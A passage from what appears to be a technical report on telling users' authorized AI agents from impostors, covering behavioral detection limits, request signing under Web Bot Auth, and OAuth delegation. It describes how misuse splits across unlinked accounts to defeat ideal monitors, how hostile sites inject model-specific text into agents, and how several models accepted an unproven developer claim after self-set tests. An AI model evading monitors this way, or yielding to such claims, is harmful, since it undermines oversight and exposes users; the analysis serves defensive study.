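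In a 2025 preprint of the study, Song and colleagues report that classifiers trained on scripted traffic were up to 98% accurate on more scripted traffic. All nine classifiers scored below 10% on the human traffic, compared with 5% for guessing among the 20 sites. The people scrolled, typed, watched videos and often stayed on one page for more than ten minutes, none of which the script did.

The training data was more of a problem than the classifiers. When Song and colleagues trained on traffic they had generated with AI agents playing different kinds of user, accuracy on real people rose to around 80%. In the preprint, accuracy fell by more than 30% when the test traffic came from a person whose browsing was not in the training data. Human recordings cost about $35 per gigabyte, compared with $10 for the agents' traffic.

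These figures do not carry over directly to agent detection, but the agent studies have a similar weakness in their human data. The only people Wang and colleagues recorded were undergraduates. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, the "humans" were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers. Their classifier's 99.3% accuracy is good evidence that the six agents differ from those two computers and from one another, but much weaker evidence about how often the classifier would mistake a member of the public for an agent.

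### The cost to honest agents and unusual users

Detectors can also block the wrong agents. In a study by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent identified itself by adding a signature to its requests. Cloudflare's Turnstile, which checks visitors in the background, never finished verifying it, so the agent could not get in. OpenClaw, which did not identify itself this way, passed. Fayolle and colleagues suspect that details of ChatGPT Agent's headers caused the delay. They also point out that a site may want to admit some agents, such as one booking a train ticket for a customer, while keeping other bots out.

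Blocking an agent can also harm the customer who sent it. Zhu and colleagues report that when the Doubao phone assistant began carrying out tasks across other companies' apps, it set off security systems on WeChat and other large platforms, which restricted many accounts and blocked services. If Alice's airline did the same, she could lose access to her booking for sending an agent she was entitled to send.

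A site that recognizes her agent can harm her even without blocking it. The agent visits many sites while comparing fares, and any hostile site among them would benefit from better fingerprinting as much as the airline would. *Known By Their Actions* explains that a site that knows which model is visiting can choose injected text that works on that model, or serve pages that make it use far more computing than necessary, at the user's expense. The site can do this without showing other visitors anything odd.

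Detectors can also mistake people for programs, and tests for bots have a poor record here. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2019), from the web standards organization W3C, gives the example of audio puzzles that ask deaf people to write down what they hear. Checks that run in the background don't need a puzzle, but they can still fail people. According to Pope Tech's *CAPTCHA challenges aren't accessible but your website can be accessible and secure* (2022), people who use a keyboard or screen reader are more likely to fail Google's "I'm not a robot" checkbox because of how they navigate.

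Behavioral detectors could easily mistake some human customers for AI agents. A blind customer with a screen reader may press a button without moving a pointer, and dictation software or a password manager may fill a field all at once, much as agents do. A classifier trained without data from such customers has no good basis for telling them from agents.

The usual error rates can hide this. Suppose 1% of the airline's human customers use such tools, and the classifier flags all of them and no other humans. Its false positive rate among humans is only 1%, but it has shut out an entire group. The airline would notice only if it measured errors for that group separately, which would require recordings from people who may not want to disclose a disability.

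Recording behavior also puts human visitors' privacy at risk. To catch agents, a site has to log how all its visitors type, scroll and move the mouse, and these logs can identify people as well as software. According to Kang and colleagues, Crichton and colleagues studied more than 150,000 users and found that a person loses 78% to 85% of their anonymity in the first minute of a new browsing session.

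A site can limit the harm by responding to a suspicious score with a request for further proof of identity instead of a refusal. Web guidance from the New Zealand Government suggests that visitors with a low reCAPTCHA score could confirm their identity by email or two-factor authentication, both of which a site can make fully accessible. In the airline's case, such a message would also reach Alice, who knows whether she asked for the change.

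## Can behavior separate an honest agent from a malicious one running the same model?

Alice's airline could fix every practical problem with its detector and still let in the stranger who copied Alice's errand. Even if the airline had fresh recordings of every agent, knew which agents had permission, and had enough computing power to find any pattern in the data, its detector could only use differences that show up in what it records. Statisticians can measure those differences, and their size limits how well any detector can do.

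### A ceiling for every detector

A trace is everything the airline records about one visit, including the pages the agent opened, the timing of its clicks, the text it typed and the changes it requested. Let P be the distribution of traces from authorized delegates, that is, how often each possible trace occurs among them, and let Q be the same for impostors.

The total variation (TV) distance measures how much P and Q differ. For any set of traces, such as all visits shorter than a minute, the share of delegates' visits that fall in the set may differ from the share of impostors' visits that do. TV is the largest such difference over all sets. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no trace could come from both groups.

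Here is an example with invented numbers:

| What the agent changes | Authorized delegates | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | 60% | 55% |
| Date and seat | 35% | 30% |
| Date and refund card | 5% | 15% |

The set of visits that change the refund card produces the largest gap, 10 percentage points, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.1.

A detector with a fixed threshold divides all possible traces into those it flags and those it lets through. Its true and false positive rates are the shares of impostors' and delegates' visits, respectively, that fall in the flagged set. Since no set has a gap larger than TV,

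true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

In the example, flagging every change of refund card flags 15% of impostors and 5% of delegates, and no other rule has a wider gap between the two rates. This includes rules that flag a trace only with some probability. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, gives the inequality in a form that also covers such rules.

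The ceiling on AUROC follows from a graph. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, inside a square with sides of length 1. The curve can never rise above the line where the true positive rate equals the false positive rate plus TV. The part of the square above that line is a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so its area is (1 − TV)²/2. Subtracting the triangle from the square gives

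AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.1, AUROC can be at most 0.595, where guessing scores 0.5. Most detectors would score below that maximum. In the refund example, the best possible AUROC is 0.556. Reaching 0.595 would require that 10% of impostors do something no delegate does, 10% of delegates do something no impostor does, and the two groups otherwise behave identically.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this formula in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* to study whether software can tell AI-written text from human writing. They note that it holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to agents' traces. The inequality behind it is older than language models. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) trace it to Le Cam's lemma, a standard result in statistics, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*.

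Sadasivan and colleagues also found that the estimated total variation distance (TV) between human text and GPT-2 output shrank as the models got larger. A text generator has to become more like a person before it is hard to detect, whereas a malicious agent that runs the same model and harness as an honest agent resembles it from the start.

### How large is TV in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured TV between authorized delegates and impostors on a real website, so 0.1 is only an illustration. If 90% of impostors' visits follow exactly the same distribution as delegates' visits, TV cannot exceed 0.1, however different the other 10% are. TV is also at least as large as any detector's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Shavit's best behavioral detector had a true positive rate of 24% and a false positive rate of 5%, so TV in that data was at least 0.19.

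The near-perfect fingerprinting scores for agent products are consistent with the ceiling, because they concern the total variation distance between products such as Skyvern and Comet, not between honest and malicious agents running the same model.

The ceiling also depends on what the trace contains. If every authorized agent attaches a digital signature that impostors cannot produce, the signature becomes part of the trace and TV rises to nearly 1. Sadasivan and colleagues make a similar point about watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that a model's developer adds to its text. They note that the ceiling for detecting watermarked text can be close to 1, but they also forged watermarks by querying a model many times and learning its pattern. A sound signature scheme prevents such forgery, because seeing any number of signatures does not enable anyone without the private key to make a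 new one.

### A million sessions

Precision falls when impostors are rare. Suppose a large travel site handles a million sessions, 1,000 of them from impostors. Its detector catches 90% of the impostors and flags 1% of the authorized delegates. It raises 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only 8.3% of the 10,890 alarms are right. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson called this effect the base-rate fallacy.

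Even this detector may be impossible. Its true positive rate is 89 percentage points above its false positive rate, which requires a TV of at least 0.89. The table shows how well the best possible detector could do on the same million sessions at lower values of TV, if it still flagged 1% of delegates.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most impostors it could catch | Share of alarms that are right |
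|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 110 of 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 510 of 1,000 | 4.9% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 900 of 1,000 | 8.3% |

With TV = 0.1, at least 890 impostors get through, and the site still stops almost 10,000 honest customers' agents.

The site could raise its threshold to reduce false alarms. To catch 900 impostors and have half of its alarms be right, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09%. That rate is hard to reach with behavioral evidence because honest customers behave in many unusual ways.

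An alarm can still be useful when TV is low. If 10% of impostors do something that no authorized delegate ever does, a rule that flags only that behavior would catch 100 of the 1,000 impostors with no false alarms. The site should use such a rule if it finds one, but it can't conclude that the visitors who pass are authorized, because 900 impostors are still among them.

### Waiting for the impostor to act differently

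One objection is that the stranger and Alice want different things, so their agents must eventually act differently. If the stranger shops with Alice's account, the stranger has to receive the goods, so the agent will at some point enter a new delivery address. To get the airline's refund for the stranger, the agent has to name a different card.

I think this objection is right as far as it goes.

 
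Differences in purpose are the main reason to expect that TV for complete sessions is above 0.

One difficulty is that the evidence can arrive too late. TV cannot shrink as a trace gets longer, because a detector that has seen twenty steps can still use any rule based on the first ten. The detector is therefore strongest at the end of the visit, when the new address appears on the last form. By then the agent has already read Alice's itinerary and perhaps her passport number. If the stranger only wanted that information, the agent never needs to enter a new address. A stranger who wants to disrupt her trip can do so with an ordinary change of flight, which an honest agent might also make.

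Honest customers sometimes enter new addresses or card numbers, as thieves do, because they send gifts, move house and replace lost cards. Suppose 60% of impostors enter a new address but only 2% of authorized delegates do. This is a strong signal, but among the million sessions, a rule that flags new addresses would catch 600 impostors and stop 19,980 delegates, so 2.9% of its alarms would be right.

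A permission check avoids much of this guesswork. If the airline can find out whether Alice's permission covers refunds to a new card, it does not need to estimate how suspicious that card is. If she allowed refunds only to the card she paid with, the airline can refuse any other card before money moves, however normal the rest of the visit looked. If she told her agent to send a present to her sister and included the address, the shop can accept the order even though the address is new.

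How well the check works depends on how specific the permission is. If Alice has only authorized her agent to "do the shopping", the shop cannot tell whether she wants a parcel sent to an unfamiliar address and would have to ask her.

### When a service can link visits

The ceiling applies to a single trace, but a service may have more than one from the same visitor. Chakraborty and colleagues made this point in reply to Sadasivan and colleagues, using the example of a social media account that may belong to a bot. One post may reveal little, but an investigator can collect hundreds.

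Small differences in behavior become easier to detect over repeated visits. Suppose each visit by an impostor has a 10% chance of revealing something that no delegate would do. Then 20 independent visits have an 88% chance of exposing the impostor. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the total variation distance (TV) between two collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. By their formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV between single samples quadruples the number needed. If the two distributions are identical, no number of samples helps.

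Sadasivan and colleagues answer that samples from one source are often not independent and that a detector may not get many of them. Both problems affect the airline, since the stranger needs only one successful visit. The airline must also know that the 20 visits came from the same party. If the visitor uses a new identity each time, the airline has 20 separate cases with one trace each.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested how much linked history helps with a related problem, detecting people who seek forbidden help from AI models over several conversations, none of which looks harmful alone. Their detector uses a language model to record which items on an expert-written list of potentially dangerous outputs each conversation produced. It combines these records for each user ID and flags the user when the combined records cover enough of the list for one type of attack.

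On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately had a precision of 96.2% but found only 44.6% of the attacks, for an F1 of 61.0%. Magnet found 75.0%, with an F1 of 84.0%. A third detector, which kept only the 20 most suspicious messages from each user's history, nearly matched Magnet, with an F1 of 81.8%. But when Isak and Dressman filled the history with copies of one attack conversation, the third detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%.

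These results show that linking conversations matters more than the exact method of combining them, but not that Magnet would work well on ordinary traffic, because Isak and Dressman used a balanced test set. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet's scores imply a false positive rate of about 3.6%. At that rate, with one attacker per 1,000 users, only about 2% of its alarms would be right. The study also covers only two kinds of harm and assumes that an attacker uses only one account.

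### When a service cannot link requests

Sun and colleagues drop the assumption of a single account. In their model, a service can see every request and which requests came from the same account, but one person may hold several unlinked accounts. They give the service an ideal monitor with perfect memory, unlimited computing power and exact information about what each request would provide.

A group of requests can leave the same record whether one person with a forbidden purpose sent them all or several people with ordinary needs each sent some. The monitor has to act the same way in both cases because nothing it can observe differs.

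Stopping misuse therefore means refusing ordinary users. If each requester gets one attempt, and the monitor cannot tell misuse from matching ordinary requests, Sun and colleagues prove that the lowest possible success rate for misuse is

1 − B/D,

where B is the expected number of ordinary requests that the monitor blocks, and D is the number it would have to block to stop all the misuse. To halve the success rate, the monitor has to block half of D. In their data, stopping everything meant refusing 17.5% of the ordinary requests that matched the misuse.

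Misuse is much easier to stop when the monitor can recognize returning customers. When ordinary users returned under familiar accounts and misuse came from new ones, the monitor could restrict the new accounts. It then stopped all the misuse while refusing only about 0.8% of the matching ordinary requests.

That advantage disappeared when requesters could try again. In the same favorable setting, Sun and colleagues calculate that misuse succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Repetition exposed the impostor after 20 linked visits, but it helps the impostor when attempts are unlinked. A monitor that independently blocks 90% of unlinked attempts will let at least one of 20 through 88% of the time. Requesters also learn from each decision what gets past the monitor, while the service never finds out whether it blocked the right person.

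Sun and colleagues tested this on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and on 11,393 ordinary requests for the same functions. They allowed each policy to refuse at most 1% of the ordinary requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. All ten policies they tested, including one with no defense, either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the misuse. For policies that stayed within the limits, misuse on types of task that were new to the defenses succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

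Better language understanding would not have solved the problem, because most of the monitors could already pick out relevant requests from unrelated traffic, with AUROCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 for five of the eight scores tested. Several also seemed to separate misuse from matching ordinary requests almost perfectly, but only because the ordinary requests all began with the same 162 characters, left over from how the researchers had generated them. When the researchers deleted this text, AUROC for that distinction fell to between 0.49 and 0.54, which is about chance. A future dataset of authorized agents and impostors could easily contain a similar flaw, and a detector trained on it would do well in testing but fail when the airline used it.

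The proof assumes that the monitor cannot tell misuse from ordinary requests. Real attackers may be careless enough to break that assumption, and the study has no data on how often it holds on live services. Sun and colleagues list ways around the limit that add information or constraints beyond the requests themselves: reliable links between accounts, a cost for creating new identities, and permissions that restrict what each requester can do.

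Linking visits helps only when the service connects each one to the right party. The stranger gives the airline Alice's surname and booking reference, so the airline would naturally link the visit to Alice. Her long, honest history might then make the stranger look more trustworthy.

### Asking the visitor to prove it

If the airline's chat desk runs on a language model, the model could try to settle the matter by questioning the visitor. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) shows why the airline should not rely on this. Abbas and Xu told five models, without evidence, that the user was one of the model's developers, and all five rejected the claim.

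Three of the models, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2, later changed their answer and accepted the claim after the user passed a test that the models had written and graded themselves. The user's answers drew on public information and general engineering knowledge, and the models had no independent record to check them against. Claude refused to set such a test. ChatGPT set one but maintained that the answers could show only what the user knew.

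The mistake gave the user no new powers in the experiment. Qwen and Mistral answered that the verified status changed nothing about access, and Llama still refused to reveal passwords and server details. The danger lies in how the surrounding software uses the verdict. If a harness saves "verified developer" to memory, another part of the system might later treat it as fact. Abbas and Xu did not test that step, and they report one outcome for each model rather than a failure rate. They recommend that only a separate component that checks real credentials be able to change a user's verified identity.

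The same applies to Alice's booking. The stranger already knows her surname and reference number, and could probably learn more about her trip from her social media accounts. Correct answers would therefore be some evidence that she sent the agent, but not proof.

### Checking identity before granting access

In computer security, one company has stopped relying on requests alone. A defender testing whether a repair works may need the same attack code as a criminal trying to break in. OpenAI has acknowledged that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. If a model treats all such requests the same way, it cannot help defenders without also helping criminals.

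In February, OpenAI announced a program for verified defenders in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and in April it extended the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's reasoning, given in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), is that the risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities.

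OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows that responses to identical requests can differ because of what OpenAI has established about the user. When a user asks for code that demonstrates a published software flaw, the default version of GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, while the version for verified defenders writes the code. When the user then asks to try it on a live system, the version for verified defenders refuses too. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group under stronger verification, carries out the test.

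OpenAI kept monitoring users after it added identity checks. Its safeguards still block verified defenders from activities such as stealing credentials and attacking other people's systems. It also warned that it may limit access to its more permissive models where it cannot see how customers use them, for example when it keeps no record of their requests. A verified identity makes monitoring more useful because it gives the company a lasting history to examine and makes it harder for expelled users to return.

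Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves. From June 2026, OpenAI required individual users of its most permissive cyber models to turn on phishing-resistant login. Organizations could instead confirm that their own login systems were phishing-resistant.

Neither the April nor the May announcement gives figures on how many malicious users passed the checks or how many legitimate defenders failed them. The program therefore shows how one laboratory responded to the problem, but not yet that the response works. OpenAI wrote in May that expanding access responsibly requires more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An identity check addresses only the first, since a verified security engineer may still have no permission to test a particular company's servers.

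## What does a signed request prove about the agent that sent it?

OpenAI can check its cyber users' identities because they have accounts with it, but Alice's airline has no such relationship with most of the companies whose agents visit its website. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, an operator signs the requests its agents send, so the airline could recognize those agents without prior arrangement.

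*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google, defines how request signing works. An IETF working group took up the draft in September 2026, and it may still change before it becomes a standard.

### How an operator signs a request

The operator makes a key pair and publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, at a standard location on its website. When its agent sends a request, the operator's software signs parts of the request and adds the website's address. The airline fetches the directory from that address and uses the public key to check the signature. The airline can keep a copy of the directory, for a day in the draft's example, instead of fetching it for every request.

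Suppose the operator's website is operator.example, and Alice's agent asks the airline to move her flight to Thursday. In simplified form, the request could look like this:

```
POST /change-flight
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: operator.example
Signature-Input: covers host, method, path, signature-agent
                 created 10:00, expires 10:05
                 keyid ba3e64, tag web-bot-auth
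Signature: 9fK2...

booking=X7Q4LM&date=Thursday
```

The first line contains the method, POST, which submits data, and the path, which is the part of the website that receives it. "Host" names the website. The last line is the body, which holds the data itself. An ordinary browser would send all of these too. Web Bot Auth adds three headers:

- **Signature-Agent** gives the address where the operator publishes its keys.
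- **Signature-Input** lists the parts of the request that the operator signed. These must include the Signature-Agent header and either the website's name or the page's full address. The method and path are optional. This header also gives the times when the signature was made and when it expires, a tag that marks it as a Web Bot Auth signature, and a key ID. The key ID is a short code computed from the public key, and it tells the airline which key in the directory to use.
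- **Signature** contains the signature itself.

To check the request, the airline assembles the listed parts as it received them and tests the signature against them. If the path has changed since the operator signed it, the test fails. Sometimes the airline can't run the test, perhaps because the operator's website is down. Meunier and Major call such a request "unverified" and advise services to treat it as neither genuine nor forged.

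### What a forger would need

Most websites currently recognize bots by other means, such as the user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. An impostor can fake this string by typing in the operator's name.

The other is a published list of the operator's IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet. An address is harder to fake, because the airline sends its replies there and the stranger has to be able to receive them. But many operators rent servers from cloud platforms that also rent to others, and Meunier and Major point out that little connects a published block of cloud addresses to the company renting them. An operator can buy its own addresses, but that is slow and expensive.

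To forge a signature, an impostor would have to steal the operator's private key or take control of the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. Both are much harder than copying a name or renting a server.

The stranger could still easily forge a request if the airline looks up keys only by their ID. Suppose the stranger publishes a key on their own website, and the airline stores it after an earlier visit. The stranger then sends a request that names operator.example but signs it with that key. The airline finds the stored key, sees that the signature is valid and credits the request to the operator. Meunier and Major therefore require services to look up the address and the key together. The operator could not detect or stop this attack, because the airline would never fetch the operator's own directory.

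If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from its directory and publish a new one. The draft provides no way to notify services that a key has been stolen, so a service that stores directories for a day could accept the thief's signatures for up to a day after the removal.

### Copying a signature

A thief who can't make new signatures may still be able to reuse an old one, which is called a replay attack. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but the thief might find a copy in a poorly secured log file. The thief could then attach the copied headers to a new request, which would appear to come from the operator until the signature expired. A hostile website that Alice's agent visits can't replay the signature it receives to the airline, because that signature covers the website's name and not the airline's.

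What the stranger can do with the copy depends on what the operator signed:

| What the signature covers | What a copy can be used for until it expires |
|---|---|
| The airline's name | Any request to the airline |
| Also the method and path | Any flight change, with any booking or date |
| Also a digest of the body | The same flight change again |
| Also a number that the airline accepts only once | Nothing, if the original has already arrived |

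Only the first row is compulsory. Meunier and Major explain that most bots only fetch pages, so requiring every agent to compute a digest of the body would slow many of them down for little benefit. Leaving the digest optional suits a search engine better than an airline, because Alice's new date is in the body. But the airline can refuse a request and ask for a signature that covers more.

The number in the last row is called a nonce. The August 2026 version of the draft by Meunier and Major advised agents to add a new one to every signature. The September version drops this advice and leaves nonces to the older standard that Web Bot Auth builds on. Checking nonces takes some work because all the airline's servers have to share a record of the ones they have already accepted.

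Expiry times also limit replay. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, which is a long time for a request that changes a booking. Operators may be stricter. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that ChatGPT agent's signatures expired after one hour, covered the method and path, and included a nonce.

Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, wrote to the IETF group responsible for web requests that he and a colleague feared the signatures "may be insufficient" for identifying bots. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would not work on another connection. The September draft does not do this. Its signatures can pass through the intermediate servers that many websites use, which would be difficult if each were tied to one connection.

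### What the signature leaves open

The stranger can probably pass the airline's check without forging or copying anything. They can open an account with Alice's operator and give its agent her surname and booking reference. The operator will then sign the stranger's requests with the same key it uses for Alice's, so both will pass.

Signatures can overcome the limits of behavioral detection only if impostors can't obtain them. But an operator that accepts an impostor as a customer will sign the impostor's requests. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

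A valid signature doesn't prove to the airline that the operator is reputable. Anyone can register a website, publish a key and sign requests correctly. If other services block that website, its owner can set up another. The airline can recognize OpenAI's requests because the signature links them to chatgpt.com, which the airline already knows OpenAI owns. For an unfamiliar website, the signature mainly lets the airline link later visits to earlier ones and build a history.

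The signature also doesn't show that an AI model chose the action. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a fixed script can use an authenticated agent's identity, just as a program can log in with a person's password.

The missing information about users is partly deliberate. Meunier and Major warn that a key belonging to one person would let websites track that person, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role instead. If Alice's agent signed everything with her own key, every shop and airline it visited while comparing prices could recognize her.

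Some operators may still give services more detail. Amazon's AgentCore Browser is a cloud browser that other companies use to run their agents. Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) describes Amazon's plan to replace the product's single key with one for each customer company. A website could then block one company without blocking the others, but it still could not tell that company's users apart.

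A request can also carry more than one signature. In Meunier and Major's example, an agent works through a remote browser run by another company. The agent signs the request, and the browser then adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. The browser's signature shows that it forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent gave it permission to act on the agent's behalf. The draft leaves such delegation to other standards.

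### Attaching more information to an identity

Several proposals would give the airline more information about the agent behind a signature. The one closest to Web Bot Auth is the Signature Agent Card, a file in which an operator describes its own agent (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*).

The card can include the agent's name, a contact address, why it collects data, how many requests to expect, and whether a user or the operator's schedule triggers its visits. Almost every field is optional.

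The card helps an airline reach the operator of a malfunctioning agent. It is weaker evidence against fraud because the operator writes it. If an operator signs a card that states a false purpose, the signature proves only that the operator made the statement. Guerreiro and colleagues also propose registries, lists of addresses where services can find cards, and warn that malicious parties may enter someone else's details.

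The Agent Name Service works more like the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses. Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a directory where agents can look each other up by name and capability. Each registered agent receives a certificate that ties its name to a public key, and anyone who looks up the agent can check the certificate before contacting it. This would help Alice's agent confirm that it had reached the airline's real booking agent. It wouldn't solve the airline's problem, because a correctly registered agent may still be working for the stranger.

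An older academic proposal, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to separating the two agents. It would give each instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, an ID linked to information about that instance and its system. Alice's session and the stranger's would then have different IDs even though they used the same model and operator. An investigator could use the ID to find out whom to contact after an incident. But the airline couldn't tell from the different IDs which session Alice had started.

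*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes adding request headers that state the agent's identity, its intent and the user it represents, along with a token linking the agent to the user's existing account. The headers would not prove that the stated intent is true. The token could prove more if the airline could check who issued it and what Alice had allowed.

### Who signs and who checks

Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six used browser names and network addresses that made them look like ordinary Chrome users.

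More operators have started since then, though often with restrictions. The table draws on the companies' own documentation: OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, and *Reducing CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth* from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business.

| Operator | What it signs | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Requests from ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | At launch, the browser can't sign in to websites or complete payments |
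| Google | Some requests from Google-Agent | Experimental |
| Amazon | Requests from AgentCore Browser | A preview feature that customers have to turn on |

OpenAI's restrictions would let its signed browser compare fares for Alice but not pay for a more expensive flight. Google tells websites to keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings because many of its genuine requests are still unsigned. An airline that rejected every unsigned request labeled as Google's would turn away real Google agents.

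Smaller operators also sign their requests. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* names Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, along with ChatGPT agent, as the first members of its "signed agents" category.

The airline would probably rely on a network company to check signatures. Many websites pay such companies to filter their traffic, and these companies have added signature checks to their products. OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as checking its signatures automatically. For AgentCore, Amazon lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and DataDome. Amazon also announced in November 2025 that the firewall it sells checks signatures (AWS, 2025).

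A valid signature doesn't guarantee entry. Amazon's firewall lets verified bots through by default, and websites hosted on Vercel need no extra settings to admit OpenAI's browser, but OpenAI tells Akamai and Cloudflare customers to add a rule that allows the browser. Amazon warns its AgentCore customers that websites may still block or slow down signed agents. In the tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent's signature didn't get it past Cloudflare's Turnstile.

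These documents show which products support signatures, but not how much traffic carries them. Meunier and Major write that most web requests have none.

### The dispute over gatekeeping

Once websites can identify bots reliably, they can admit only the bots they have approved. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, fears that this will close off much of the open web. EFF supports protecting websites from bots that overload them, but it argues that websites could also use signatures to block competitors and dissidents, or to charge anyone who wants automated access. Researchers, archivists and startups might not be able to afford fees that large AI companies could pay.

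Other critics worry more about Cloudflare than about websites. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, praises the signatures but objects to the program through which Cloudflare approves bots. At the time, an operator had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policies and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removed bots whose traffic stopped. A new or specialized agent would struggle to generate that much traffic. Nemethi thinks these rules make Cloudflare's label more reliable for its customers and protect Cloudflare's business from competitors. Nemethi's group now promotes a competing way to verify agents.

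Companies that collect web data have an even more direct interest. The data company Sequentum, for example, would lose business if more websites blocked scrapers. Its chief executive, Sarah McKenna, raised objections with the IETF in November 2025. In *Mission-Critical Web Data Use Cases & Web Bot Auth Implications*, McKenna (2025) argues that businesses and public bodies rely on current web data for major decisions, and that blocking scrapers leaves these organizations unable to see what is happening.

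Meunier answered some of these concerns in *Beyond IP lists*, several months before EFF published its criticism. He and his colleague wrote that anyone can compile a registry of agents, host it anywhere and share it, and that a website can use several registries at once. They wanted to avoid locking in Cloudflare's customers or small websites. More recently, Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* described the company as "one option, not the whole stack."

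The September draft partly supports this. An operator can publish a key without anyone's approval, and a service can check it without a contract with the operator. Meunier and Major also write that a website can infer nothing about the sender from a missing signature and has no grounds to treat the request differently.

But the draft lets each website decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests, and EFF is worried about that decision. Default settings can matter more than the standard's advice. Amazon's firewall already had a rule that blocked unverified AI bots, and the 2025 update exempted bots with verified signatures, so a signature can determine whether an agent gets into a website that uses the rule.

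*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that websites most often respond to agents by denying them access, and that a few network companies enforce this for many sites. So the concentration of power that critics fear already exists without widespread signing. The study recommends signatures anyway, because they would let small operators and research tools prove their identity without paying for their own IP addresses. But the same few companies could still turn them away.

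The companies behind the standard would benefit from its adoption. Cloudflare sells the filtering that uses the signatures, Google runs agents that need access to other companies' websites, and Amazon does both. They have less reason than EFF to worry about who gets left out, though their commercial interest doesn't make their technical arguments wrong.

Some non-profits that run web crawlers already accept that their crawlers have to identify themselves. One is Common Crawl, which publishes an archive of web pages for researchers and others, and is the kind of organization EFF wants to protect. Its engineer Thom Vaughan writes in Common Crawl's *Notes from HTTP Workshop Basel and IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) that a crawler that doesn't identify itself honestly "is asking to be blocked, and increasingly will be."

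A competing proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), describes a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit how many requests they make, without linking a request to a particular sender. This would make it harder to track agents or single out a competitor's, though somebody would still have to decide which bots are wanted.

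## How can an agent prove what its principal permitted?

Alice's operator signs her requests and the stranger's with the same key, so the airline needs evidence from Alice herself. Many websites already collect such evidence through OAuth, a system for giving software limited access to an account. People use it when a website asks whether an app may read their calendar.

### Why not share the password?

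*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems Alice would face if she gave her agent her airline password. The agent's software would have to store the password, typically in readable form, and could do anything Alice can do in her account for as long as the password worked. If she gave the password to several programs, she couldn't shut out one without changing the password and shutting out the rest. A break-in at any one of them would expose her whole account.

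The airline can't tell such a login from Alice's own, and it can't enforce her €200 limit because nobody has told it about the limit.

With OAuth, the agent gets its own credential, called an access token. An authorization server asks Alice for permission and issues the token. The airline can run this server itself or trust one that another company runs. The process has six steps:

1. The agent sends Alice's browser to the authorization server, along with a description of the access it wants.
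2. Alice signs in there, so the agent never sees her password.
3. The server shows her the request, and she approves it.
4. The server sends her browser back to the agent with a short code.
5. The agent's software sends the code to the server and proves its own identity.
6. The server issues the access token, which the agent attaches to its requests to the airline.

The stranger can start the same process with another copy of the agent, but has to sign in as Alice at step 2. Knowing her surname and booking reference won't be enough if the server requires a proper login. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a login method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.

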